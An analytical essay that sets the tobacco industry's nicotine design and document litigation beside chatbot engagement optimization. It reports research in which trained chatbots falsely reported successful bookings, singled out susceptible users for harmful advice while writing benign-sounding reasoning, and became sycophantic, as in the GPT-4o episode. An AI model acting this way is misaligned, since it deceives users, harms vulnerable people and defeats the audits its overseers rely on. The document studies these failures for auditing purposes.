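The resulting collection of 1,381 documents was a skewed sample, because it began with what one paralegal could reach and company lawyers had written many of the documents. But it mattered a great deal to the FDA. David Kessler, then its commissioner, testified that the evidence of intent became substantially stronger that May, when he read the 1960s memo about "selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

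Jeffrey Wigand, who had worked in research and development at Brown & Williamson, helped the FDA mainly by telling it which projects and patents to look for. He met Kessler several times in confidence and was exceptionally anxious. Four former Philip Morris scientists also talked, and Kessler knew some of his informants only by code names. Kessler did not treat any informant as reliable until his team had corroborated what the person said, so the informants were most useful for pointing to evidence that somebody else could check.

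### What the FDA found without a lawsuit

The FDA looked into nicotine informally in 1992 and 1993 and began its formal investigation on February 28, 1994. It published a proposed rule about a year and a half later and finished the rule after another year. The companies answered questions and received visitors but chose what to show, so investigators also used sources the companies did not control: patents, court exhibits, customs records, and the papers of the industry's public relations adviser, which a historical society in Wisconsin had kept.

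The government already had some of the best evidence. Alexander Spears of Lorillard had told Congress that official yield figures gave "easy proof" that nobody manipulated nicotine, since nicotine had fallen along with tar. The FDA asked the Federal Trade Commission for the figures. They showed that sales-weighted average nicotine had risen since 1982, the earliest year in the computer database, while tar had fallen, a pattern the commission had never looked for in its own data.

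The FDA's laboratory in St. Louis measured the nicotine concentration of the tobacco in three versions of Philip Morris's Merit. It was 1.46 percent in the regular cigarette, 1.67 percent in the light version and 1.99 percent in Ultima, the lightest. The company had told Congress that filters catch tar more efficiently than nicotine, but that cannot explain differences in the tobacco itself, so somebody had put stronger tobacco in the lighter cigarettes. The laboratory also found that nicotine varied as little between cigarettes as a drug does between tablets, but this is weaker evidence of intent because any large manufacturer wants its units to be alike.

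When FDA staff visited Philip Morris's plant in Richmond, Virginia, company representatives insisted that the ratio of tar to nicotine was fixed at 15 to 1. That evening, the FDA staff checked the published numbers and found a light brand with a ratio closer to 10 to 1. They asked for its formula the next day, and the company acknowledged that the ratio could change. The industry later confirmed in writing that leaf blending was one of its main ways of controlling nicotine.

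### Y-1

Brown & Williamson had bred a high-nicotine tobacco. At a meeting on May 3, 1994, the FDA official Ann Witt asked the company's executives whether they had done so, the Roanoke Times reported. They denied it and said it was not feasible. According to Kessler, they said voluntary industry agreements ruled out growing or selling such tobacco in the United States. A company lawyer added that Brown & Williamson might have given some money to university studies.

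Wigand had told the FDA to look for a patent on a high-nicotine tobacco developed by conventional breeding and genetic engineering. The agency's research librarian searched patent databases and found one filed in Brazil, in Portuguese, and the FDA obtained two independent translations. The patent belonged to Brown & Williamson, and the inventors worked for the company and for a contractor, DNA Plant Technology. It described a plant called Y-1 whose leaves were about 6 percent nicotine by weight, significantly more than other varieties.

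Investigators next found an American patent application for the same plant. The patent office had not approved it, and the company had appealed. It abandoned the appeal about a week before Kessler first testified to Congress on March 25. The FDA also had evidence that Y-1 grown in Brazil had entered the United States. When officials confronted the company with this in June, its representatives admitted growing, breeding and genetically testing high-nicotine plants. They said they had wanted to maintain nicotine while lowering tar.

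Brown & Williamson had already used Y-1 tobacco in about five varieties of cigarettes sold in the United States, probably from the Viceroy, Richland and Raleigh families. It held between 3.5 and 4 million pounds of Y-1 in inventory, with more in Brazil. The FDA also learned that someone had shipped Y-1 seeds to Brazil when doing so would have broken American law. Kessler later saw a document, written days after the tobacco executives testified in April 1994, in which company officials told colleagues in Brazil that they no longer had a "requirement" for Y-1.

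The FDA reached this point without the best internal evidence. The government's later lawsuit produced a 1985 memo in which a Brown & Williamson scientist compared test cigarettes made with high-nicotine tobacco to the matching styles of Merit and found that the test cigarettes' ratio of tar to nicotine was 25 to 30 percent lower. Kessler was not aware that the company had ever given the FDA this memo.

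Y-1 is therefore about as well established a case of deliberate design as any in the tobacco record, supported by a patent, a stockpile, a list of brands and an admission. This evidence does not show that people who smoked those brands became more dependent. BioCentury's *DNAP Contests Kessler's Accusations* (1994) reported the contractor's complaint that Kessler had distorted its role, but that dispute does not affect what Brown & Williamson admitted about itself.

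The denial failed because the company had sought a patent on the plant, which required describing it to a patent office. Someone investigating a chatbot company could look for a similar conflict in its patents or investor presentations, where it may have reason to boast of something it plays down elsewhere.

### Minnesota and the fight over privilege

In June 1994, Representative Henry Waxman, who chaired that year's congressional hearings, asked Philip Morris for its documents on nicotine manipulation. He told the House in 1995 that the company had refused, with minor exceptions (Congressional Record, 1995). Waxman used the House floor to make public documents he had obtained from other sources.

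During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. In 1994 Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies. The state sought to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies turned over millions of pages but withheld others under attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep their communications with lawyers confidential. A related rule protects papers prepared for litigation.

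Privilege has an exception for clients who use a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Because the proof may be in documents the other side cannot see, courts at first require only a threshold showing. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* reported that Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick found in May 1997 that Minnesota had made this showing. He cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud. The companies were then withholding about 150,000 documents.

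The number of documents in dispute later passed 240,000. Minnesota Daily's *State wants judge to allow release of tobacco documents* reported that Mark Gehan, a court-appointed special master sorting through the claims, recommended in February 1998 that the companies release about 39,000 documents, roughly one in six. Fitzpatrick ordered the release on March 7, and an appeals court upheld the order, but the state's supreme court then paused it. The companies handed over the documents in April, after the US Supreme Court refused to step in, and the jury began to see them with less than a month left in the trial.

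The companies had a serious argument against release. According to *Minnesota Supreme Court blocks release of tobacco documents* (Stawicki, 1998), a lawyer for Philip Morris said the memos contained lawyers' views on the strengths and weaknesses of the case, which is what privilege exists to protect. In the Los Angeles Times' *Court Orders Release of Industry Documents*, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds complained that neither the courts nor the special master had looked at the documents. That was an exaggeration, since Gehan had reviewed samples and recommended that many groups of documents stay protected. But a ruling by category will get some documents wrong. The alternative was to read all 240,000, which would take one person about two working years at one minute per document.

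Imwinkelried and McCall, in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*, criticize the outcome from the opposite side. They argue that Gehan relied only on the traditional rules of privilege and fraud, and so neglected the public's interest in research on product safety. They think a company's findings about whether its product is dangerous deserve separate consideration. That would matter for any AI company that runs its user studies through its legal department.

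The papers that emerged included more evidence that lawyers had directed the companies' research on smoking and health, according to *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court* (McCallum, 1998). Minnesota settled on May 8, 1998, just before the jury was to begin deliberating. The lawsuit had taken four years and more than a dozen interim appeals, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Ciresi Conlin, *State of Minnesota & Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota*).

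### How the settlements kept the files open

Defendants can get their documents back after a settlement, but Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, insisted that the tobacco settlement make the discovery documents public, which Glantz describes as a break with precedent. The companies had to place the documents in two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one for British American Tobacco (BAT) in Guildford, England, and keep both open for ten years.

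Later in 1998, 46 other attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the major American companies. It required those companies to publish their litigation documents on their own websites as well as in the Minneapolis depository. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, BAT never had to build a website because it was not a party to the agreement. Anyone who wanted its files had to travel to Guildford until researchers raised the money to copy the whole depository. Their digital version appeared in 2008. The Minnesota settlement and the 1998 agreement led to the release of about 70 million pages, according to *Open doorway to truth*.

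But neither settlement produced a ruling on what the documents proved. The Minnesota case settled before the jury gave a verdict, and the 1998 agreement ended the other states' lawsuits in exchange for yearly payments and limits on marketing. The ruling came in *United States v. Philip Morris*, which the Justice Department filed in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organized crime that also covers patterns of fraud by businesses. Judge Kessler's 2006 decision, which included the findings on nicotine manipulation, held that the companies had violated this law and misled the public for years about the dangers of smoking.

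A fraud case depends on what the defendants knew when they made their statements, so their internal files were central to this one. Because the defendants could challenge the government's exhibits and witnesses in court, the court's findings are better evidence than quotations in a campaign leaflet. The court issued those findings after seven years of litigation, twelve years after the executives testified.

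Judge Kessler also required the companies to keep publishing documents from smoking and health lawsuits until 2021. A later agreement settled the details and committed four companies to paying a total of $6.9 million to improve public access (UCSF, 2011). The obligation ended in September 2021, and the Minneapolis depository closed to the public.

### What stood in investigators' way

Even with access to the records, investigators could miss a practice because they did not know what the company called it. Brown & Williamson's staff called adding ammonia "root technology", so a search for "ammonia" could miss a relevant memo. Different companies also used "free", "unbound" or "extractable" nicotine to mean similar things. Former employees were valuable partly because they knew the vocabulary.

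Companies also kept awkward research outside their own laboratories. The industry funded studies through the Council for Tobacco Research, which notes from a 1978 meeting of industry lawyers and executives describe as an industry "shield" and a "front" for what they called special projects. Lawyers chose these projects, and the council's scientific board did not review them. According to a document from the leaked collection, one reason to prefer outside research was that in-house work, "if it goes wrong, can become the smoking pistol in a lawsuit".

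Ian Uydess, a former Philip Morris scientist, told the FDA that the company was measuring smokers' brain waves at different levels of nicotine in Cologne, Germany. An American court would have more trouble obtaining records there than in Virginia, whether or not the company chose Cologne for that reason.

Philip Morris also kept results unpublished. Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, who ran its experiments on rats that gave themselves nicotine, told the FDA that the company had repeatedly stopped them from publishing. The agency confirmed this with a journal editor who had documentation that Philip Morris was making them withdraw work they had submitted to the journal.

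Destroyed files are the hardest obstacle to assess. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's lobbying bodies, treats its findings as conservative because tobacco companies have a history of destroying documents. The evidence in a particular case can be less clear. A memo shown at the Minnesota trial described how R.J. Reynolds "invalidated" about 15 research reports a year, for reasons that included misinterpretation of data. The memo proposed having researchers rewrite objectionable sections instead. But the Minnesota Daily noted that nothing presented in court that day suggested the company had actually removed reports from its files.

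### The archive

The UCSF library turned the leaked papers and the settlement documents into a permanent public archive in 2002, starting with 40 million pages that the companies had given to the state attorneys general. By September 2021, its tobacco collection held just over 15 million documents totaling 92.5 million pages. Glantz counted 1,033 papers, books, reports and news stories based on these documents.

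The archive has since expanded well beyond cigarettes. *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* (Tasker) counts more than 26 million documents, including more than 6 million on opioids that the library holds jointly with Johns Hopkins University. Files from Juul Labs, the e-cigarette company, came from two sets of settlements. In 2021, North Carolina became the first state to settle, and its settlement required a public repository under a public university in the state. That settlement produced nearly 3 million documents, and a 2023 settlement with six other states and the District of Columbia added more than 2 million.

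The Juul files are probably the closest model for a chatbot company's records, because they come from a recent business with emails, investor reports and customer support tickets. Publishing such files takes a lot of work. UCSF's *Documents reveal targeted tactics of e-cigarette marketer* (2024) describes how archivists have to check that birth dates and home addresses are blacked out, convert the files and index them. An AI companion's files would be much more sensitive, since they could include users' private conversations.

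### Five kinds of record

Most of those millions of documents do not help prove intent. The ones that do fall into five kinds, each supporting a different part of the case.

Specifications are the best evidence of what a company built, but they rarely include the reasons for the design. A fax between two Brown & Williamson employees listed five of the company's brands as products with Y-1. The equivalent records for a chatbot would be its standing instructions, the rules for scoring its replies in training, and its notification settings.

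In dose-response experiments, researchers vary an ingredient and record how people respond. A research plan in the Congressional Record (1995), apparently from Philip Morris, describes giving smokers a choice between 0.3 and 1.2 milligrams of nicotine with tar held at 24 milligrams. Their preferences varied with sex and usual brand. The researchers next planned to test doses within that range while varying the ratio of nicotine to tar around a midpoint of 0.07, which is typical of natural leaf. That midpoint is almost exactly the 15-to-1 ratio of tar to nicotine that Philip Morris told the FDA was fixed.

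Such experiments are strong evidence of what a company knew, and their results can be evidence of a product's effects. In June 1994 another Philip Morris researcher reported that raising the pH of tobacco strengthened smokers' brain-wave responses and subjective reactions, a result that does not fit easily with the later blood studies of ammonia. But Philip Morris said it had never used the results of its secret nicotine research to create products, and the experiments alone cannot disprove that. Auditors can more easily check whether a company used the results of an A/B test, because its release log should show which version it gave to everyone afterwards.

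Analyses of rivals' products, such as Brown & Williamson's study of Marlboro, are better evidence of what the analysts believed than of what the rival did. In a 1980 file note, the company compared Marlboro, at a smoke pH of 5.9, with the lower-nicotine Merit, at 6.4. The author calculated that both delivered about a third of a milligram of free nicotine, or 29 percent of the total in Marlboro and 50 percent in Merit. The standard formula gives about 1 percent and 2.5 percent at those pH values, so the company was either measuring something else or badly mistaken. The note is still good evidence of intent, because its author wrote that the company had the expertise to "build" a low-tar cigarette with as much free nicotine as a Marlboro.

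Business targets are evidence of motive. R.J. Reynolds's ten-year forecast, which Kessler dates to March 15, 1976, described 14-to-18-year-olds as a growing part of the smoking population and called for a successful new brand in that market. The forecast is damning evidence that the company wanted teenagers as customers, but it doesn't establish how any cigarette would hook them. Nearly every company has growth targets, so a target for daily use of a chatbot means little until someone connects it to a design choice. Philip Morris's files contain such a connection in a report that data on nicotine and acetaldehyde could predict cigarette sales with 96 percent accuracy.

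Memos about risk show what a company knew and feared. Philip Morris staff wrote that DeNoble's research "strengthens the adverse case against nicotine as an addictive drug" and was at odds with the industry's public position. Combined with the public denials, these statements are strong evidence of deception. They are weak evidence of intentional design on their own, because a careful company with an innocent product would also write down what might go wrong. Auditors should be wary of treating every risk memo as a confession, because AI companies would then learn to stop writing them.

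### Misleading quotations

With this many documents, a determined reader can find a sentence to support almost anything. For example, someone could argue either side by quoting selectively from the Philip Morris papers on DeNoble's work. The papers also support the company's point that nicotine was a weak reinforcer in his experiments, and they record that in the early 1980s he had doubts about whether it was addictive "because the data wasn't there".

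Even fair-minded researchers have to leave out most of the documents they find. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* narrowed more than 15,000 documents to about 416. It also looked up the documents numbered just before and after the important ones. Lawyers stamp a serial number, the Bates number, on each page they produce, so neighboring numbers often lead to the rest of a file.

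Elias and colleagues, whose searches on Philip Morris and addiction returned more than 40,000 results, arranged the documents in a timeline so they could tell a change in the company's position from a disagreement among its staff. They left out claims they could not support with other documents, and when a passage was ambiguous, they searched for the people and projects it named. They all read and reread the documents they used.

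These methods cannot recover what the companies still withhold. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, a study of how the industry dealt with a scientific committee, found that some key drafts remained unavailable because of privilege and confidentiality claims. The study presented extensive evidence that company scientists, lawyers and executives coordinated what they told the committee, but concluded that the written record alone could not prove that this coordination changed the committee's report.

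## How engagement becomes a training target for chatbots

Someone at Philip Morris had to choose stronger tobacco for the lightest version of Merit, but a chatbot company can make its product harder to stop using without anyone choosing how. The company picks a metric, such as the share of users who return the next day, and training or testing finds whatever raises it. An auditor therefore needs to know where in training and testing such a metric can be used.

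### A reward with two terms

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with a reward model that scores each reply as

r = q + λe

Here q is the quality of the reply, e is the engagement it is likely to produce (for example, the chance that the user writes back), and λ is the weight the developer gives to engagement (0 if engagement is ignored).

In a hypothetical example, someone who can't sleep after a quarrel with a sister messages a chatbot at one in the morning. The chatbot has three possible replies. The numbers are illustrative.

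| Reply | q | e | r at λ = 0 | r at λ = 0.6 | r at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: suggests leaving it until morning and putting the phone away | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| B: sympathizes and asks to hear the whole quarrel again | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | **1.02** | 1.65 |
| C: calls the sister jealous and claims to understand the user better | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | **1.80** |

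Reply A scores highest when the engagement weight λ is 0, B when it is 0.6, and C when it is 1.5. A and B tie at λ = (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4, and B and C tie at λ = 1. The developer only raised a weight, and nobody had to plan reply C. In this conversation, A scores highest at any weight below 0.4, so a developer who raises the weight in small steps may see nothing wrong for a while.

Rewards used in practice have more terms. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer as reward signals, and says that their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

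The developer also has to measure q, and if it relies on ratings from users who enjoy flattery, the model can drift towards reply C even at λ = 0. An auditor who finds no engagement term in the training code therefore still has to ask how the developer measured quality.

### Other points of entry

Engagement can also become a target when a company chooses between finished models. Suppose it runs an A/B test on several versions and releases the one that brings the most people back. Even if it trained none of them on engagement, the versions will differ somewhat in warmth, flattery and persistence, and the test favours whichever traits raise return visits. Over many updates, this works like a slow form of training that scores whole models instead of single replies.

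Editing a chatbot's standing instructions, called the system prompt, is a faster way to change its behavior than retraining it. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt of a sycophantic model on a Sunday night to tone it down, before it had replaced the model. A company could use the same method to make a chatbot more clingy.

Some chatbot characters are openly designed to encourage engagement. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes an animated companion from xAI that tells users to "sit, relax, take my hands". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that a character with apparent needs of its own makes users feel responsible for it, most visibly when it pleads with someone who is trying to leave.

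Memory is harder to classify because a chatbot that remembers a user's illness gives better advice and is also harder to replace. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Notifications are a simpler case. A company can vary their timing and wording and count how many people open the app. This measures only engagement unless the company also checks whether those people were glad to be interrupted.

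### Chai's experiment

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an unusually frank account of engagement optimization. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that engagement and entertainment were the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot. They started with GPT-J, a freely available 6-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

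They then trained a much smaller reward model on what users did. One version predicted whether the user would keep writing after a reply, another predicted whether the user would press the button that asks for a different reply, and a third combined the two. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself did not change, so an auditor who inspected only its training would have missed this selection step.

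To test this, the company split new users into groups for 30 days and compared each reward model with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 percent of users would normally be active on day 30, a 30 percent improvement would raise that to 13 percent. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real.

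The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so an auditor who looked only at minutes or messages would have misjudged which version retained users best. The second label is close to an ordinary measure of quality, since people rarely replace a reply they like. Some of the increase in retention may therefore have come from better replies.

The paper is good evidence of effect and excellent evidence of design, but it has almost nothing on harm, because the company did not measure whether users were lonelier, slept less or regretted the time they spent. The abstract reports conversations up to 70 percent longer, but the largest gain in the results is about 54 percent, from a reward model combined with a differently trained chatbot. Several figures in the text are still placeholders marked "X".

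Irvine and colleagues also planned to use each new batch of conversations to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model. They released the anonymized conversations and labels for others to build on. By 2026, De Freitas put Chai at 4 million users, compared with Character.AI's 28 million. Brown & Williamson had kept its handbook on ammonia for its own blenders, whereas Chai published the equivalent. This makes it hard to accuse Chai of concealment, but it also makes clear what the company was trying to do.

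### Models that single out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests for manipulation, which Chai's researchers did not look for when they optimized for engagement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then repeated the process.

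The conversations covered therapy, booking a ticket, advice about a risky choice, and politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the chatbot began to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear that. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but the user could not see this. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking because admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down.

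At first every simulated user rewarded this behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users reward sound advice and only 2 percent reward encouragement of harmful behavior. The chatbot learned to use background details to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behavior in the 2 percent while giving the others appropriate advice. Those details usually hinted that a susceptible user was gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, but the result held without such hints.

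Auditors can miss this problem if they rely on averages. If 2 percent of users are susceptible and someone tests such a model with 50 randomly drawn user profiles, the chance of including no susceptible user is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The models trained on user feedback also often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the difference disappeared when 2 percent of users were susceptible.

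The obvious remedies also had limited success. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

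Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers caution that this text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. It is a poor substitute for a candid memo in an investigation, because a model that exploits a user may still write that it is concerned for that user's welfare.

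It is uncertain how far these results apply to real products. The researchers decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harmful replies, so the experiments cannot show how many real people do. They trained on ratings, which are related to return visits but don't measure them. Their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and attempts at longer ones made training unstable. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. The experiments did show that a model can learn to identify a susceptible minority of users even when nobody designs the training for that purpose, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is likely to have such a minority.

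### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a mainstream product is GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Sam Schechner and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal describe how OpenAI trained it in an article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two replies and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal and called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

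Early versions that relied heavily on this signal improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also brought people back, and one person who had worked on the model described the increase in daily users as "a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that overusing the signal could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on it in later updates.

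In the spring of 2025, OpenAI prepared another update that, by its own account, added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As in the example of the three replies, even a small new term can change which reply scores highest if it also weakens the term that had kept the previous winner ahead.

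*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and sent a handful to A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

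OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Some expert testers were uneasy about the update, called HH, but its metrics were good, and OpenAI released it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model." The rollout finished on April 25. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery, and by April 28 OpenAI had begun to withdraw the update.

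The two accounts agree on the decision but differ in what they report about the A/B tests. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but for this update it reports only that users liked the model. The four employees report a higher daily return rate. If they are right, engagement was part of the case for releasing HH, whereas tests showing only that people liked the replies would point to a problem with misleading ratings. The A/B results would settle the question.

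In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company rolled the model back to GG, a version from late March, but this did not fully correct the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG. The company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, a less flattering model, became the default in August.

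Many users disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by year's end. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing.

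OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day and that some were protesting. That would be about 800,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in 2025. The figure probably understates the model's appeal because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

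### A target without a plan to harm

The comparison with tobacco is difficult here because a chatbot can learn behavior that its developers never specified. The blender who added an ammonia compound could read in the company handbook what it did to nicotine. Nobody at OpenAI needed to write "flatter the user" to get a flattering model, and OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited flattery. Williams and colleagues rewarded their chatbot for satisfying users, and it learned to lie about bookings, without being taught to, because the lies satisfied them.

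An investigator who searches a chatbot company's files for an admission of harm may find only a dashboard, a target for daily users and a series of well-meant experiments. These are evidence that the company optimized for engagement, but they don't show that anyone meant to harm users or even knew the product was harming them.

The case then depends more on what the company knew and when. With HH, staff whose job was to notice such problems gave a warning before the release. OpenAI staff had also argued about emotional dependence since 2020, when Replika was using the company's models. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." That is her recollection of a debate in which colleagues argued that adults should be free to choose. But a company that keeps optimizing for a metric after its own staff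 have described the side effect is in a different position from one that finds out afterwards.

A company's later actions are also evidence of its intent. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, published an explanation and promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the A/B results look good. The cigarette companies did nothing comparable with their nicotine research. But OpenAI also left GG in place for months, then set a growth target because the safer model was less popular. Neither fact proves intent, but both are easier to judge than what anyone was thinking in April 2025.

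Whether this training harms users is a separate question. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't establish how many crises the training signal caused, and OpenAI says the extent of AI's causal role is unsettled.

### The companies' case

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI introduced break reminders for long sessions the same day it published the post.

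The same statement says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a reasonable inference for most people, who also return to a good dictionary because it is useful. But return visits are a measure of engagement, and in the Chai experiment they rose by a quarter while conversations barely got longer. A denial about time spent does not cover return visits, much as the cigarette companies' denials about the amount of nicotine did not cover its form.

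Cost is a better argument for the companies. Suppose, again for illustration, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent to generate. Someone who asks for 300 replies a month costs $3, and someone who asks for 3,000 costs $30, so the company loses money on the heavier user. Chai ran into a version of this limit. Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four made conversations almost 14 percent longer, but each doubling of the candidates doubled the computing cost, and slower replies drove users away, so the company stayed with four.

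The cost of running a chatbot gives its maker a reason to discourage endless conversation, but not to discourage dependence, because a subscriber who cannot do without the product will not cancel. OpenAI has reason to care about cancellations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that its cancellation rate remained a challenge.

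The companies can also point to published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave, and OpenAI has said that the document explicitly discourages sycophancy. This gives outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to, which the cigarette makers never offered. But the standard was already in force when OpenAI released HH, and rules about replies do not determine which metric a company uses to choose between two models that both appear to follow them.

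### How advertising changes the incentive

Advertising weakens the argument from cost. Until 2026, every conversation with a free ChatGPT user cost OpenAI money and earned nothing directly. The company launched ads in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, so an extra conversation with a free user can now earn enough to cover its cost.

ChatGPT's ad business has grown fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100,000 advertisers to date. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes the chief financial officer's figure of $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales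 on November 30, up from $2 billion before the holidays.

Even the higher figure is about $2.50 per user per year across 1.2 billion people. That would not cover hours of conversation every day unless replies were very cheap, but it gives the company a reason to want more users and more visits from each.

The kind of use that ads encourage depends on what advertisers are buying. OpenAI sells them access to people who are comparing products and deciding what to buy. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that interprets what a user wants over several turns before it auctions the ad space. A longer conversation about renovating a kitchen gives this system more information about what the user wants. A conversation about a quarrel with a sister is probably worth much less to advertisers. Ads may therefore push ChatGPT more towards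 becoming something people consult before every purchase than towards becoming a companion. However, a reward for return visits would not distinguish between these uses, because it would count a lonely user's return the same as a shopper's.

Companion apps offer conversation as their product, and De Freitas writes that the consumer apps typically make their money from engagement. Claypool cites industry data showing at least 337 companion apps earning revenue worldwide, with combined revenue projected to pass $120 million in 2025, and average daily use of up to 93 minutes on Character.AI. He also cites a business school case study that describes Replika's own research, which found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as trauma, terminal illness or divorce.

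That finding makes Replika's pricing more troubling. When the company began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. The people who find it hardest to leave are also the most likely to pay, so a company in that position can single out its most vulnerable customers without a reward model.

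## How to tell compulsive use from use that people value

A person who opens Replika every night may be unable to stop or may enjoy it, and the company's usage log could look the same either way. An auditor who suspects that a product works against its users therefore needs some measure of user interest, meaning what people would endorse on reflection. The main candidates, each of which can mislead if used alone, are stated regret, failed attempts to cut down, willingness to accept limits on future use, the results of randomized breaks from the product, and later well-being.

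### Regret and failed attempts to stop

The easiest method is to ask people. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a survey of about 2,000 American adults, more than half of whom felt they used their smartphones too much. About 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth and about 42 percent wanted no change, a difference that a usage log would not show.

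People may say they should use their phones less because it sounds respectable, much as they say they should read more. They may also regret how much they use their phones without regretting having one, and only 19 percent said their phone made their life worse. A chatbot can also influence the user's answer. For example, someone whose companion chatbot keeps praising their relationship may report no regret.

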